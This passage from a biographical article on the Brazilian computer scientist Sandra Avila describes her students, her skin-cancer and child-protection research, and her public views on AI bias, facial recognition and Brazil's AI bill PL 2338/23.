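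Her largest line of work outside medicine aims to help law enforcement recognise child sexual abuse imagery. Her main collaborator in this area is Jefersson dos Santos, with whom she supervised Camila Laranjeira's 2025 doctoral thesis at UFMG. Several of the projects study a substitute task, such as recognising what kind of place a photo shows. Avila and dos Santos also supervised master's theses in this area by Pedro Valois and Thamiris Coelho, which won the Human Rights Academic Recognition Award of Unicamp and the Vladimir Herzog Institute in 2023 and 2024 respectively.

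The language projects are more recent. In her 2024 master's thesis, supervised by Hélio Pedrini and Avila, Jhessica Silva evaluated ethics tools on language models developed in Portuguese. Unicamp has since listed her among Avila's current students, with a project on the same subject. Diego Moreira, also a student of Pedrini and Avila, completed a doctorate in 2025 on models that combine images with text in several languages. That year, Gustavo Bonil, a student at Unicamp's institute of language studies, analysed how large language models write stories about white and Black women.

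Nina da Hora finished a master's thesis on facial recognition in May 2026, supervised by Avila and Marisol Marini. The thesis is called *Algoritmos, poder e subjetividade: Epistemicídio computacional no reconhecimento facial* ("Algorithms, power and subjectivity: Computational epistemicide in facial recognition"). Epistemicide means the destruction of a people's ways of knowing. The project's earlier title was about how differences in facial geometry affect recognition algorithms across ethnicities. Judging by the titles, the project moved from measuring errors towards critiquing the technology.

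The list gives first jobs only for doctoral graduates and postdocs. Fornaciali became a data scientist at the Albert Einstein hospital, and Edson Bollis, who wrote the thesis on citrus mites, became one at the bank Itaú. The others went into academia. Bissoto took a postdoc at the University of Bern, Moreira took one at Unicamp, and Laranjeira became a professor at the federal institute IFMG. Leo Ribeiro, a former postdoc who had worked on the child-protection research, became a professor at the University of São Paulo.

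## What has she said in public about AI, bias and regulation?

Avila said in a 2021 interview and again on a 2023 podcast that people in her field should talk less about technique and more about ethics. Most of her public statements are about discrimination, and her most personal example comes from her research on skin cancer.

### The essay on eugenics

In September 2023, the blog of CASTAC, a committee of anthropologists who study science and computing, published *The Day I Discovered I Was Collaborating on a Eugenics Project*. Avila co-wrote the essay, although it refers to her as "she" throughout. The other author is probably Marisol Marini, an anthropologist at Unicamp. Avila had told the story while recording a podcast with Marini in April 2023, and the essay cites "(Marini)" without a year or a reference list entry, as if Marini were citing herself.

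When Avila's group began to work on skin cancer, one of the dermatologists it consulted recommended leaving out images of fingernails, palms and feet because they were "confusing samples". Avila later realised that Black people's melanomas most often appear in these places. Melanoma there is rare in every population, but it makes up a much larger share of cases among Black people because they get few melanomas of other kinds. Without such images, a classifier learns little about the melanomas that Black patients are most likely to have. According to the essay, doctors often overlook the feet too, which is one reason why these patients tend to be diagnosed late.

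Avila already knew about another gap, that the public image collections showed white skin. Her team had not chosen that, but it had followed the advice about nails, palms and feet. In Mundaréu's *Todo laboratório é sobre pessoas* (2023), the podcast episode made from the April recording, she said she cried a lot that day because she wanted to make technology that helped people but was working against them.

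Eugenics usually means trying to "improve" a population by controlling who has children. The essay argues that medicine and technology can protect some lives and neglect others without anyone having a racist plan, and that this continues something of Brazil's openly eugenic policies of the past. It does not accuse the dermatologist of eugenics in this usual sense, and it leaves open whether the advice was meant to harm anyone.

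The story supports a charge of exclusion much better than one of eugenics. The essay includes the question of whether an algorithm that misses cancer in Black people has something in common with preventing births, but describes it as rhetorical and leaves it unanswered. The advice could also have a mundane explanation, since nails and soles look different from other skin and dropping unusual images makes a small dataset easier to learn from. That would not make the resulting classifier safe for the patients it left out.

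The essay is more convincing on collaboration. A computer scientist usually can't check a dermatologist's advice and has to trust it, which the essay calls "epistemic dependence". Differences in prestige make it harder to object. The essay describes Avila as a young Black woman relying on a profession that has great authority in Brazil and treats whiteness as normal. It argues for more equal, less hurried collaboration, and for scientists to talk more about their failures.

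It doesn't propose a procedure. One modest option would be to record each group of images a project drops, the reason, and which patients are excluded as a result. Someone with no training in dermatology could then at least ask about those patients.

### "Automating racism"

In her 2021 interview with Carreira, Avila said that developers were automating racism, often unintentionally, because they did not question what they were building. She traced bias to several sources. Some comes from history. Brazil's prisons hold more Black people than white people, so a program that learned from prison data whom to arrest would tend to pick Black people. Some comes from accidental patterns. For example, some programs for detecting Covid in chest X-rays had relied on marks elsewhere in the image instead of the lungs, much as her group's skin classifiers had relied on the area around the lesion. The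 technique itself and the people who interpret its results can also add bias.

The remedy for bias depends on its source. More photos of Black patients should help a skin-cancer classifier, but a model trained on more prison records would learn the old pattern more thoroughly. For historical bias, Avila proposed rebalancing the data so that the model does not learn the pattern.

Her other proposals were practical:

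- Developers should first ask what problem they are solving, and for whom.
- A model should come with a leaflet, like a medicine, saying what it is for and when not to use it.
- Developers should test it on cases that are as varied as possible.
- Teams should be diverse, so that someone thinks of those cases. She gave what she called a silly example, an Instagram hair-colour filter that worked on someone with straight hair and failed on her own curls.

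She also thought that big technology companies' tools for detecting bias worked, but only for particular kinds of data and problems.

The leaflet is probably the strongest of these ideas. A diverse team helps, but Avila was on the skin-cancer team and still noticed the missing images late. A leaflet for that classifier would have had to include the warning "not for nails, palms or soles", and whoever wrote it would have had a reason to ask who gets melanoma there.

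She was stricter about facial recognition, which she said nobody should be using. She said researchers could study it, but not while it was already being used on the public. When police arrest an innocent Black person because of a false match, she said, that person is a victim twice, both of being singled out for their skin color and of the mistake.

Avila combined two objections to facial recognition. The first is that the systems make more mistakes on dark skin, which better systems might fix. The second is that they hurt people whom society already treats badly, which could remain true of a perfectly accurate system if police used it mainly against those people. She did not say whether the second objection would be enough by itself. She also overstated the legal position when she said that facial recognition had been banned around the world. Some cities had banned their own agencies from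 using it, but most countries had not.

Avila still saw benefits in AI. She compared it to electricity, a technology that people would come to expect everywhere, and looked forward to treatments fitted to individual patients and food production with less waste. She said the debate over what to regulate was still at an early stage, but she expected regulators to reject some applications and thought developers should start fixing the problems before they were forced to.

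She was gloomier about Brazilian science, saying that investment was falling drastically and universities were suffering. The country lacked programmers, let alone specialists, she said, so companies had begun paying universities to train people. She was impressed by what researchers managed with so little and wondered what they would do with proper funding.

### AI for whom?

On 30 September 2025 Avila presented to the special committee on AI in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Brazil's Congress. The committee was considering PL 2338/23, a bill to create a general legal framework for AI. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 regulates uses of AI by risk. It forbids some uses, places extra duties on those who build or run high-risk systems, and gives people affected by such systems rights including an explanation and human review. It restricts live facial recognition in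 public places but makes exceptions for policing, so it is weaker than the ban Avila wanted in 2021.

Her slides, *Sistemas de IA, IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas* (2025), begin by defining a machine that "learns" as one that has become more precise at a specific task, according to a specific metric that a person defined. The definition ends with a closing quotation mark but has no author's name, so she was probably quoting someone.

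An invented example shows the practical consequences of the last part of the definition. If a classifier is right for 90% of white patients and 50% of Black patients, and 95 of every 100 test images show white patients, its overall accuracy is 88%. A developer who chose overall accuracy as the metric would see a good result, even though accuracy for the worst-served group is only 50%.

In her slides, Avila then asks "Who?" in three ways. Whose interests and goals does AI serve, and which priorities become services while others are ignored? Who does the work, and who is shut out of it? Who benefits, and who is neglected or harmed? Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein ask nearly the same questions about data science in their book *Data Feminism* (2020), and Avila was teaching a course with the same name that semester. Her slide uses "services" instead of the book's "products", which suited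 a session about AI in public services.

In the Mundaréu episode, she described facing all-male panels when she applied for professorships. She stopped wearing red nail polish to the selection exams and mentioning her outreach projects. In 2016, after she described a project that taught programming to girls from public schools, a panel member advised her not to say "feminist" things because it looked bad. As a professor, she noticed that male students asked to join her group without wondering whether they were good enough, while women waited until their CVs were perfect. So she began deliberately encouraging women, and her group now has many more women than men.

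The slides contain no recommendations on specific articles of the bill, though she may have made some aloud. Her questions are a good starting point for a legislator, but they don't settle what the law should require. The 2021 leaflet would be easier to turn into law. For instance, a duty to publish a system's error rates for each group of users would help answer the question of who benefits.

The bill was still not law a year later. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote and wanted agreement with the Senate first, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026). Any changes the Chamber makes go back to the Senate, so a deal beforehand could save time. The deputy in charge of the text, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco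 Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported in July that the vote would wait until after the October elections. The Chamber was still discussing the bill on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

### Doctors and clinics without a dermatologist

Avila has consistently said that diagnostic AI should support doctors, not replace them. She told Jornal da Unicamp, the university's newspaper, that the final decision must always be the doctor's, in remarks that F3 Notícias repeated, apparently in 2019. She also warned against concluding from her group's results that the machine was better than doctors. In 2021 she told Carreira that she preferred the term "augmented intelligence" for this use, meaning that a person and a machine do a task better together.

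Avila wanted the tool to be used where specialists are scarce. Many health centres and whole towns in the countryside have no dermatologist, she said in *Digital diagnosis*, an article published in 2020 or later in Pesquisa FAPESP, the magazine of the São Paulo research foundation. Doctors there could use the software to decide whom to refer to a specialist. She told Jornal da Unicamp that the chance of a cure is 97% in the early stages of melanoma, but that people often first notice the lesion when it has probably advanced and the chance has fallen to 14%.

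These are also the places where the tool would probably work worst. Pesquisa FAPESP reported a success rate of over 90% on dermoscope images but 70% on phone photos, and towns without dermatologists often lack dermoscopes too. The group hoped to attach a dermoscope lens to a phone. That might close much of the gap, but it would not supply the missing images of dark skin.

Leaving the final decision to the doctor also offers less protection there, because a general practitioner who uses the program when no dermatologist is available is less likely than a dermatologist to spot its mistakes.

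Whether an imperfect tool does more good than harm therefore depends a lot on how the clinic uses it. In an invented example, staff working alone refer 50 of every 100 patients with melanoma, whatever their skin colour, while the program flags 80 of 100 on light skin but only 40 of 100 on dark skin. If staff simply follow the program, light-skinned patients are better off than with no program, but dark-skinned patients are worse off. If staff refer everyone whom they suspect or the program flags, at least 50 of every 100 patients with melanoma are referred in each group. The second rule seems clearly better, although it leaves a gap between the groups and sends more false alarms to already scarce specialists. It also works only if staff don't become less careful when the program finds nothing.

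Avila has taken a more cautious position than that. In the 2023 essay she is determined to release the tool only when it is robust and works for everyone, which the essay presents as a small act of resistance to the pressure for speed. The group had models that it said were over 95% accurate, but no finished software. While it waits, some people whom the tool could already help will be diagnosed late. But without a test on Brazilian patients with dark skin, nobody could say whether the real numbers looked like the invented ones above, so her caution seems justified until someone runs one.

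Avila told Pesquisa FAPESP that Brazil needed a database reflecting its own diversity, and her team hoped to get images from hospitals. Another group, led by the engineer Renato Krohling at the Federal University of Espírito Santo, was already building a Brazilian collection. Its photos were taken with phones in a programme in which teachers and students treat farmers. The collection also included patient data, the location of each lesion on the body and how the case developed.
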